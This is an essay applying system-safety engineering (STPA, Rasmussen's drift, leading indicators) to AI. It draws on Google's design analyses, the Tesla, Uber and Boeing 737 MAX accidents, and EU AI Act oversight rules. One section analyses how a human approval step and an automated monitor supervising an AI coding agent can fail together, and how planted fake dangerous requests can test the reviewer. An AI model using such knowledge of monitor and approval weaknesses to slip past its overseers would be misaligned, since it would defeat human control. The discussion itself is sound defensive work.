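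Engineers had put a lot of work into the rule for adjusting quotas but understood the feedback much less well. Falzone and Treynor Sloss have found the same imbalance in many other systems. They report that analyses that each took "engineer-weeks" have turned up hundreds of scenarios, with a wide range of consequences. Nobody knows how many of these would ever have caused an outage.

A later case is easier to judge because the engineers found the flaws before building anything. The system's job was to put road closures on Google Maps, and colleagues had already approved its design. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, show how it could have left a closed street open on the map:

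1. An outside company sends a file of current closures, and the system compares it with the previous file.
2. The new file includes 25th Street, so the system tries to add that closure to the map.
3. The attempt fails, and 25th Street stays open on the map.
4. The next file also includes 25th Street. The system finds no difference between the two files, so it never tries again.

The design relied on the previous file as an accurate description of the map. In Leveson's terms, this was a wrong model of the process, and the engineers corrected it by giving the system feedback from the map itself.

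Klein and colleagues present this as a flaw in which no component failed. That is a little generous to STPA, because the chain of events starts with a failed attempt to add a closure. An engineer using FMEA would also ask what happens when that attempt fails, and might have found the same flaw. STPA did, however, find a flaw that the ordinary design review had missed.

In Google's podcast interview *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that a first session of an hour and a half revealed three problems. Five engineers eventually found seven design flaws after analysing only about a fifth of the control structure. They spent about 27 hours in total finding and correcting the flaws, an average of less than four hours each. Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing such flaws after launch takes months.

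Google's engineers chose which cases to present, and none of their accounts compares outage rates for systems with and without an analysis. To make that comparison, Google could take a few dozen new designs, randomly assign half to STPA and half to a second ordinary review of the same length, and count the outages over the next two years. This would show whether STPA prevents more outages than extra review does. But the trial would only measure outages, which a company notices quickly and has strong reason to prevent. Harm to people outside the company is often harder to notice, and the company may have less reason to look for it.

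### People who work on machine learning

Research on AI is at an earlier stage. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

The participants' existing practice was improvised. They had no common definition of risk. Some thought in terms of harm to users, others in terms of human rights or their company's published principles. They usually began by listing possible harms, through brainstorming, reading or imagining worst cases. Engineers then ran tests designed separately for each project. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but some companies let teams decide whether to take part. Participants said that after launch they had no rigorous way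 to identify harm unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported it.

The obstacles were mostly organisational. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, and a safety review slowed down both. People who found a problem often had no authority to get it fixed. One manager had no guidance on what counted as fair enough and worried about being liable for a wrong decision. Participants also doubted that the right people were involved, since consulting outside experts took time and teams tended to see risks from an American perspective.

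A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people in machine learning "to write down a model of the entire system", which STPA requires in its second step. This could be a reason to adopt STPA, because it would force teams to do work they now avoid, but they could also produce poor system diagrams.

The interviewer explained STPA and FMEA in about five minutes each, using examples about a surgical technique and a car tyre, and discussed each with participants for about ten minutes. Participants liked the structure of both. They thought STPA was better at showing how a model fits into a larger decision, and liked that it starts with the people who could be harmed, but they thought it would need more training and coordination between teams. Some doubted that commands and feedback could represent social life accurately, and they questioned how either method would work for a model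 with no defined use. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it.

That request was reasonable, but the interviews couldn't meet it. None of the interviewees had safety engineering expertise or analysed a system, so their answers are first impressions. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this. They also mention an earlier study in which Martelaro and others interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Several researchers on the 2022 interview study, including Rismani, later argued for system safety in AI. Her sepsis, insulin and image analyses meet only part of the request, because they had no comparison group.

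### The cost of an analysis and the skill of the analyst

The time an STPA takes varies with how much of the system the analysts cover. Besides the 27-hour analysis of road closures, Google's *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that collected training material on generative AI. Three people met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 hours of work in total. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". In the interview with Google, Klein said that his colleagues rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first fifth. Stopping there is sensible if the aim is to improve a design with little effort, but a partial analysis is a weak basis for claiming that a system is safe, since the remaining four-fifths might reveal the worst hazard.

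Finding people who can do the analysis is harder than finding the time for it. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a two-day course on drawing control structures. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the teachers struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. Choosing the right level of detail was especially hard to teach. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes representing software with perhaps millions of lines of code, so the analyst has to decide what to leave out. In one real case, four boxes were enough to show that a controller lacked information it needed, but a different four might not have revealed the gap.

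Google then offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. It filled up within days, but only about half of the people registered came, and most who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Holthaus says that learners need guidance from someone experienced until they have enough experience themselves. Published successes may therefore depend a lot on a few experts, such as Thomas and Klein, and a company whose staff work from the handbook alone may get much less from the method.

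Researchers could measure how much the results depend on the analyst by having separate teams analyse the same design. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is 60. The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain that neither team found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if the same person trained them.

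A company may also prefer not to know about the hazards a better method would find. Experts in the FAA project pointed out that a firm that finds new problems this way has little reason to tell its regulator, because doing so could delay approval and raise questions that its competitors don't face. Thomas and Van Houdt report that withholding these findings also keeps regulators from gaining experience with new methods.

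### The dispute over probability

STPA leaves out likelihoods on purpose. Leveson argues that nobody can know them for new, software-heavy systems, and that engineers who invent them may dismiss a real hazard as too unlikely to matter. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the probabilities of individual failures into a figure for the whole system. Slides from AVIATE (2024), a University of Illinois research centre, raise the same objections to it as Leveson does to the older methods, and add that it doesn't work for human error in complex systems.

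In FMEA, changing one score by a single point can change which failure gets fixed first. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the three scores to set priorities. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 5 gets 90 points, so it ranks below one with scores of 4, 5 and 5, which gets 100. If the first failure's likelihood were scored 3 instead of 2, it would get 135 points and rank higher. Few people could defend a 2 over a 3 for something that has never happened. One research scientist whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said of social risks, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely."

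Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment reply that people have to make decisions before they can be certain. A company with a hundred hazards and the money to fix ten has to rank them. A regulator who allows some systems and forbids others has to set a threshold. In their view, people who refuse to estimate probabilities still rely on such estimates, but leave them unstated, so nobody can challenge them.

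Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that answers customers' questions. It has found two ways the agent could leak private data and can afford to fix only one. In scenario A, the agent sends one customer's details to another, which trials suggest would happen 20 to 40 times a year. In scenario B, the agent exposes the entire customer database. That has never happened, and experts put the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year.

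| Scenario | Customers affected each time | Expected number affected per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 to 40 |
| B, small company | 10,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
| B, large company | 1,000,000 | 10 to 1,000 |

Rough estimates are enough to show that the small company should fix A first if it wants to protect as many customers as possible, even though the experts disagree about B by a factor of a hundred. For the large company, the ranges overlap, so the estimates don't settle the matter. It would need to know whether B's chance is above 1 in 25,000 a year, which would make B worse, or below 1 in 50,000, which would make A worse.

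Testing could estimate A well but not B. If 1,000 independent trials produce no leak, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The company would need about 30,000 trials without a leak to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Leveson's objection is therefore much stronger for rare disasters than for frequent mishaps.

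An STPA might instead show that the agent has permission to read the entire database, although it needs only one customer's record at a time. The company could remove that permission without estimating anything, and doing so could cost very little. But if both repairs were expensive, the STPA wouldn't show which to choose, and it could never show that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

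A diagram of the control structure can also reveal a mistake in a risk calculation. Suppose a monitoring program misses 1 leak in 100, and so does an employee who reviews the agent's messages. If their mistakes are independent, 1 leak in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose the diagram shows that the employee sees only messages that come with the monitor's assessment. An employee who trusts that assessment might miss half of the leaks that the monitor missed, and then 1 in 200 would get through, fifty times as many. The diagram gives the company a reason to distrust the figure of 1 in 10,000, but the company would have to measure the actual rate.

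In the interview with Google, Snover called the MIT approach absolutist because it requires engineers to deal with every scenario, which he thinks suits a nuclear plant but not commercial software. As a compromise, Klein's team at Google ranks scenarios by the number of ways each could happen and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing it. This avoids guessing at probabilities, but the number of ways depends on how finely the analyst divides them, and one common cause can matter more than ten rare ones. Ranking by cost also puts expensive repairs last, even when they would prevent the worst losses.

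## Human operators and the design of oversight

Many safeguards depend on a person, such as an official who signs off a benefits decision, a physician who responds to an alarm, or a programmer who approves an AI agent's next action. When that person misses something, the usual explanation is operator error. Dobbe's fourth lesson is to look for the cause in the operator's environment and change that environment.

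MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives Leveson's example of train coupling, which killed about 16,000 railway workers and disabled 170,000 in seven years of the late nineteenth century. Railway managers blamed the workers' mistakes. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand.

Leveson distrusts the still common claim that pilot error causes 70 to 80 percent of aircraft accidents. The less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to blame the operator, and reports mention operators' actions that do harm but rarely those that prevent it. Hindsight bias makes this worse by leading investigators to overestimate how easy the accident was to foresee. They also treat a broken rule as the cause, although people adapt written procedures all the time, even in nuclear plants, and almost always without harm. Leveson wants investigators to ask why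 an action made sense to the person at the time.

### Different pictures of the same system

Leveson points out that operators and designers have different mental models of a system. Designers form theirs before the system exists, and it describes average behaviour. A design gives a valve one closing time, for example, but each real valve closes a little faster or slower. Operators start with training based on the designer's model and then learn from experience. Repairs and new uses change the system, and the manuals are often out of date. Operators learn where the current limits of safe behaviour are partly by occasionally crossing them.

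Dobbe also includes the people whom the system affects, who form their own expectations of how it will behave, as a pedestrian does when she expects an approaching car to brake. With AI, these expectations can quickly become wrong. A programmer may learn over several months that an agent always asks before it deletes files, and one software update can make that belief false.

Automation also makes it harder for operators to keep their mental models accurate. Engineers install it because it does a job better than people, and then ask people to monitor it. Those people may have only the information the computer provides, and they lose the skills needed to take over.

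### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer and passed underneath it, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the trip from the car's data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. The longest gap between detections was nearly six minutes. His last action was to set the speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, almost two minutes before the crash. When the truck turned left across his path, he had at least ten seconds to notice it, but he neither braked nor steered. Investigators could not determine why he was inattentive.

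Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic. In the owner's manual, it told drivers to use the steering function only on highways with entry and exit ramps, where such traffic is rare. But the software also worked on other roads, including this one, which had ordinary junctions. It would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there, although it could have identified the type of road from the car's map data.

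Tesla's check on the driver's attention was also weak. The car measured force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to pass the check. At that speed the first warning came after one to five minutes. A United Nations rule then about to take effect in Europe called for a warning after 15 seconds and for the system to switch itself off after a minute.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways the manual warned against. The NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing drivers' attention. Board member Christopher Hart added that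 very few owners read the manual, and that the name "Autopilot" may lead people to think they don't need to pay attention.

Tesla shortened the warning times and made the steering function unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings, but drivers could still use the function on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019 another driver died when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The second death shows that Tesla's changes had not removed the hazard, but not that they were useless, because nobody can count the crashes they prevented.

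### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards the phone.

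| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | The software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
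| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's training course for operators did allow for them. It used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for people crossing this way, and operators said they encountered such people routinely.

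Uber suppressed braking for that second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when one began. If the software could not prevent a collision within its braking limit, it would not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

The company had also removed other safeguards. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

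Uber's supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators, but in the year before the crash the company still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. So Uber knew that operators looked at their phones, but it responded as if the problem were limited to those 18 people.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

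In both reports, the probable cause is what people on the road did, and the company's design comes second. Leveson objects to the same division in the report on the Cali air crash, which blamed the crew and listed the confusing automation only as "contributory". But the NTSB had good reason to mention the Tempe operator's conduct. She broke a rule she had been taught, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. One can hold her responsible and still conclude that Uber, which employed 254 operators in Tempe to watch cars that seldom needed them, should have expected some of them to look away.

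When Uber resumed testing nine months later, its safety changes did not depend on finding a more disciplined operator. The cars drove at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each. Volvo's braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer suppressed its own braking. If the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. In Uber's simulation, the newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

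### Designing an approval step

Dobbe lists three principles from Leveson for sharing control between people and machines: redundant paths, incremental control and error tolerance. They apply, for example, to a programmer supervising an AI agent that writes and runs code. The programmer approves or refuses each command before the agent runs it.

Redundant paths give the operator several ways to reach a safe state, so that a single error cannot block all of them. The programmer might have a stop button, and a way to cancel the agent's passwords from another computer in case the button doesn't work. Colleagues could also be able to stop the agent. Leveson notes that on an aircraft carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, because flying round again is almost always safe there. It is less safe at a busy city airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close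 to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could also leave the data in a worse state. Engineers have to make sure that stopping is safe before they give everyone a stop button.

Incremental control means dividing a critical action into steps, with enough time and feedback between them for the operator to change course. The operator in Tempe did not have that time, because the alarm came a fifth of a second before the impact. The agent could apply its change first to a copy of the system, then to 1 percent of users and then to everyone, and the programmer would see the results after each step.

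In an error-tolerant system, people can notice and reverse a mistake before it does serious harm. For example, deleted files could remain recoverable for a month, and payments could wait a day before leaving the account. When an agent needs a person's approval, the screen should show the actual command as well as the agent's description of it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its description will probably repeat the mistake.

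Reversible actions also need less approval, which leaves more time to review the rest. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and 1 in 500 would do serious harm. A programmer who spends 30 seconds on each request spends 100 minutes a day on review and sees a harmful request about every two and a half days. Now suppose that 190 of the requests are easy to reverse and can't do serious harm, so the agent carries them out without asking. In the same 100 minutes, the programmer can spend ten minutes on each of the remaining ten requests, of which 1 in 25 would do serious harm.

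The higher share of harmful requests should itself help, because research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A better agent will therefore tend to get a less careful supervisor. A company can measure this by slipping harmless imitations of dangerous requests into the queue and counting how many the programmer approves. Without a test like this, the company knows only that someone clicked "approve". Researchers had to compare the hospital doctors' choices with the patients' health to discover how little the doctors corrected their algorithm.

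### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to a human supervisor when oversight is poorly designed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the control room had no direct reading of a critical water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, were misled, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, although it also found systemic problems.

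Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, which only partly fits her concept of a moral crumple zone. The operator could have watched the road, and doing so would probably have saved the pedestrian. But she had no control over the suppressed braking, the Volvo system or the number of people in the car. It is fair to blame her in part, but blaming only her would make her a moral crumple zone.

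The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that help to decide who gets public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest, so a benefits office has to check which date applies.

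The Act leaves cars largely to other legislation, but the Tempe operator is still a good test of its list of requirements. She would have met most of them on the day of the crash. She had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits, and she had the authority to take over and could do so by braking, steering or pressing a knob. The Act does mention over-reliance, but telling people about it does little to counter the effects of hours of uneventful watching. Dobbe cites Amba Kak and Ben Green's warning that human oversight under the 2021 draft may end up "rubber stamping" harmful systems while frontline staff take the blame.

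If regulators decide that a stop button and a training course are enough for officials to oversee a system "effectively", an official with 59,000 files to check could become a moral crumple zone even though the oversight complied with the law. Regulators could instead ask for evidence of how many errors officials catch, how long they have for each file and whether they suffer for overruling the system. The provider and the office would then have to show that the oversight works before anyone could blame an official for missing an error.

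### When human control makes things worse

Adding a person can also reduce safety. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps had started automatically, and the journalist Mike Gray, whom Elish quotes, said that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not shut them off. Taking control away from people can also be dangerous. When an Airbus landed in Warsaw in 1993, its software did not detect that it was on the ground, partly because of water on the runway. According to Leveson, a feature meant to prevent a dangerous action in flight then stopped the pilots from braking until it was too late.

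Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes safety analyses of the miles its cars drive with no one at the wheel. They indicate that its cars are involved in around 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo produces these analyses itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

If the reduction is 80 percent, Waymo's cars would have 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If Waymo put a supervisor in every car, and the supervisors prevented half of those 20 crashes but caused 12 others by braking and swerving needlessly, the total would rise to 22 and passengers would be worse off. Preventing half is probably optimistic, because few people could stay alert in a car where they almost never have to intervene. Waymo's data can't be used to measure the effect of adding supervisors, since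 it compares driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision.

Uber's car in 2018 was an unfinished prototype that could not reliably recognise a person crossing the road, so it needed an effective human backup. Leveson wrote in 2011 that people would have to keep or share control until there was enough confidence in the automation to do without human monitors, and that few systems had reached that point. Waymo's figures suggest that driverless cars may be reaching it on the roads where they have been measured. People would still decide where and in what weather the cars may drive, and when to take the whole fleet off the road. Someone who reviews reports from thousands of cars can notice that twenty of them have made the same mistake, which a supervisor sitting in one car could not.

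## How safety erodes in use, and how organisations can notice

Safeguards often weaken long before anyone gets hurt. Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one about five months before the crash in Tempe. A second person would have made no difference on any trip where the software worked or the first operator was alert, so the cut could seem to save money without making the cars less safe. Dobbe's sixth lesson, that systems migrate towards higher risk, is about savings of this kind. The idea goes back to Jens Rasmussen.

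### Why work drifts towards the edge

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. People have a lot of freedom inside this space because instructions never settle every detail. Staff keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers press for whatever costs less, and staff prefer whatever takes less effort. Together, these tendencies push work away from bankruptcy and overload, and so towards the boundary of safe operation.

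That is why he thought the movement was predictable, even though no single step is. Suppose a team has 100 units of safety margin and makes one small change a day to how it works. Because of cost pressure, each change has a 55 percent chance of using up a unit and a 45 percent chance of restoring one. After 1,000 days, the team will on average have used up the whole margin. Someone watching the changes would need to see about 400 of them to distinguish the trend from chance, and by then about 40 units would be gone. It is therefore safer to measure the remaining margin than to wait for a trend.

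Backups make the margin harder to see. If a plant has several layers of defence and one stops working, nothing visible happens. How far one person can safely go then depends on what other people have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different parts of the business had accepted excess loads, taken on too many passengers or put the crew under time pressure, and none of them could see how these decisions combined. He concludes that preventing the final mistake would probably only have postponed the accident until something else set it off.

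His evidence comes largely from court reports on disasters, which leave out organisations that noticed their drift and corrected it. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the pressure better than it predicts whether or when an accident will follow.

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to use up the extra margin, and campaigns help only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

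### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) treats it as a sign that an assumption the design relied on for safety is no longer true or is becoming doubtful.

There were many warning signs before a gas leak at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant was losing money, and its owner, Union Carbide, had ordered cuts. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm sounded, so the alarm could no longer give early warning that the tank was heating up.

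Collecting more data does not solve the problem by itself. NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and Leveson reports that none of them helped to predict the loss. She wants each indicator linked to a named assumption and an action. She chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's life, rather than how likely they are to fail. This leaves a long list, and she concedes that deciding what to check, and how often, is a large part of the work.

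For an AI example, take the benefits office whose officials check a fraud model's flags. Suppose its safety depends on the assumption that officials clear 95 percent of wrongly flagged households. The office could test this every month with planted cases, as a company can test the programmer who approves an AI agent's commands:

1. It takes 100 old cases in which a flagged family turned out to be innocent, changes the names and dates, and slips them into the queue.
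2. It counts how many of them the officials clear.
3. If the count is below 90, it stops sending repayment demands until it knows why.

If officials do clear 95 percent, this alarm would go off by chance about once in seven years. If their performance fell to 85 percent, it would go off in about nine months out of ten. The result should go to someone who has no savings target and has the power to stop the demands. The planted cases contain only the kinds of mistake that the office has already discovered, so the test can't show how well officials handle other kinds.

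### Audits, investigations and reports

Dobbe describes three channels through which an organisation can learn about mistakes it has not yet discovered.

An audit collects evidence on whether the safety constraints hold in daily operation and whether the reasoning behind the design still applies. The results go to managers, and sometimes to a regulator. Audits fail when staff change their behaviour in anticipation, when the auditor depends on the people under review, or when nobody acts on the findings. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found most of the problems that later led to it, including leaking valves and faulty gauges, but Union Carbide never made sure they were fixed. Dobbe follows Leveson in recommending audits that carry no punishment and cover every level, including the managers who commission them.

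Accident investigations try to explain why a loss happened. The company may investigate, or an independent body such as the NTSB may investigate and publish its findings. An investigation comes too late to help the first victims, and investigators can stop at the first convenient cause. Companies may also not follow the recommendations, as when the NTSB advised Tesla to confine Autopilot to suitable roads and Tesla did not.

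Incident reporting is the only one of these channels that depends on people volunteering information. Staff report near misses and worries, and their reports should reach someone who can change the system. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't license or punish them. People stop reporting if the form is confusing, if they never hear back, or if they fear the report will be used against them. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, since a rise may mean that the work has become more dangerous or that staff have begun to trust the system.

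### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, which was already selling a more fuel-efficient competitor. The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

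Dobbe blames competitive pressure and says Boeing bypassed checks on how the 737 MAX's new engines would affect the autopilot. The reference to the autopilot is slightly inaccurate, because MCAS, the flight-control software involved, worked only when pilots were flying by hand. Kroll and colleagues focus on the evidence Boeing gave regulators. Boeing argued that a similar system had performed well on a military tanker, the KC-46, but the two versions differed in important ways, and pilots did not learn of the differences.

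The case looks like erosion if we compare what the design relied on with what Boeing knew or had changed. Much of this information comes from a US House committee investigation that ended in 2020.

| Safety assumption | What undermined it |
|---|---|
| The software acts only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moves the tail slightly | In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far |
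| Pilots will correct a false activation within about four seconds | In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator |
| The tanker's good record applies to the MAX | The tanker's version compared two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one |
| A warning tells pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagree | In 2017 Boeing learned that the warning did not work on most of the aircraft |

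Each assumption could have had an indicator. A rule requiring a new hazard analysis whenever the software was given more power would have applied in 2016. We know now which assumptions mattered, but the simulator result already existed six years before the first crash. Boeing also had a financial reason not to look too closely. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and treating MCAS as new and important could have triggered that discount.

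The Federal Aviation Administration also had a warning from its analysts, who estimated after the first crash that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The agency had measured the risk but had not decided in advance what result would lead it to ground the fleet.

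Rasmussen's theory explains only part of this, because it describes people who each make a reasonable local saving without seeing the whole system. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, and calling that deception "drift" makes it sound more innocent than it was.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how people get used to danger. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had suffered damage on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". A few engineers warned that it was too cold to launch, but the pressure to go ahead was stronger. According to Leveson, tests years earlier had also disproved the assumption that the seals would fail independently of one another, but nobody had recorded this in the database at the NASA centre that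 made the launch decision.

### Just culture and liability

People are more likely to pass on warnings if they don't expect punishment for doing so. This is the reason for Dobbe's seventh lesson, that blame is the enemy of safety. He takes the remedy, a *just culture*, from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot. In a just culture, an organisation settles how it will judge risky acts before it has to judge one. Dekker wants it to decide three things:

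- how the process works, which must be separate from performance reviews and allow appeals
- who takes part, including people who know the work at first hand
- who chooses those people, so that managers do not simply impose the outcome

System safety gives each controller a defined responsibility, so managers and regulators have to answer for their part in an accident as well as the operator. Dobbe says it is a misreading to object that companies will use this approach to escape liability by blaming "the system", so that nobody in particular has to pay or resign. Protecting an employee who reports a mistake also does not protect the employer in court. Boeing's liability did not depend on finding a guilty individual. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in its 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, while a jury acquitted the one Boeing pilot they had charged.

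The reply works for staff, but victims may need the same confidential reports to prove that a company knew about a hazard. A law could protect the identity of whoever filed a report while requiring the company to disclose the facts. Without such a rule, a company could have an excellent just culture and still tell nothing to the people it harmed.

### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster, but organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They sort these failures into six "unlearned lessons" and relate each one to AI.

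| Unlearned lesson | Past disasters | Expression in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies talk of a "race" and release unfinished products as infrastructure |
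| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms or route it through lawyers |
| Safe components don't make safe systems | Chernobyl, cybersecurity incidents | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Kicking the can | Uber's crash, Air France 447, Chernobyl | A "human in the loop" takes the liability |

Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed. An AI developer could similarly rewrite a safety test that its new model had failed.

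The matches vary in quality. Kicking the can fits well, because the Uber crash is itself an AI accident and prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. For incentives and rush, Kroll and colleagues describe working conditions but name no AI accident that resulted from them. The conditions are real enough, since practitioners interviewed by Rismani and her colleagues also said that companies rewarded launches, but there is less evidence that they have caused harm than the table suggests. Some of the historical examples also have problems. Investigators never established why the Scorpion sank, and Chernobyl appears under three headings, which suggests that the categories overlap.

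As an example of poor risk perception, the paper also discusses the hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness. The example fits that heading but not the main argument. At NASA, some engineers knew about the danger but could not get others to act. The algorithm's developers were worried about bias but had not seen it in their choice of what to predict, so a better reporting channel would not have revealed it. Letting outside researchers examine the data did help.

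Kroll and colleagues selected disasters and looked for common causes, so they can't say how many organisations have the same faults and never suffer a disaster. Their table is more useful as a list of questions to ask a company than for predicting which companies will have an accident.

They also caution that appointing an official critic does little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality, and that paperwork can become a ritual. They argue that the organisation needs to agree beforehand that a certain warning will be decisive. Their example is the "error budget" that Google and other technology companies use to prevent outages. A service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can still overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult.

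This works partly because outages hurt the company itself. Kroll and colleagues think that when the harm falls on outsiders, the commitment has to come from outside pressure, such as regulation.

### What AI companies must report

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the national authority in the country where it occurred. Providers have 15 days from becoming aware of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for the most disruptive incidents. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

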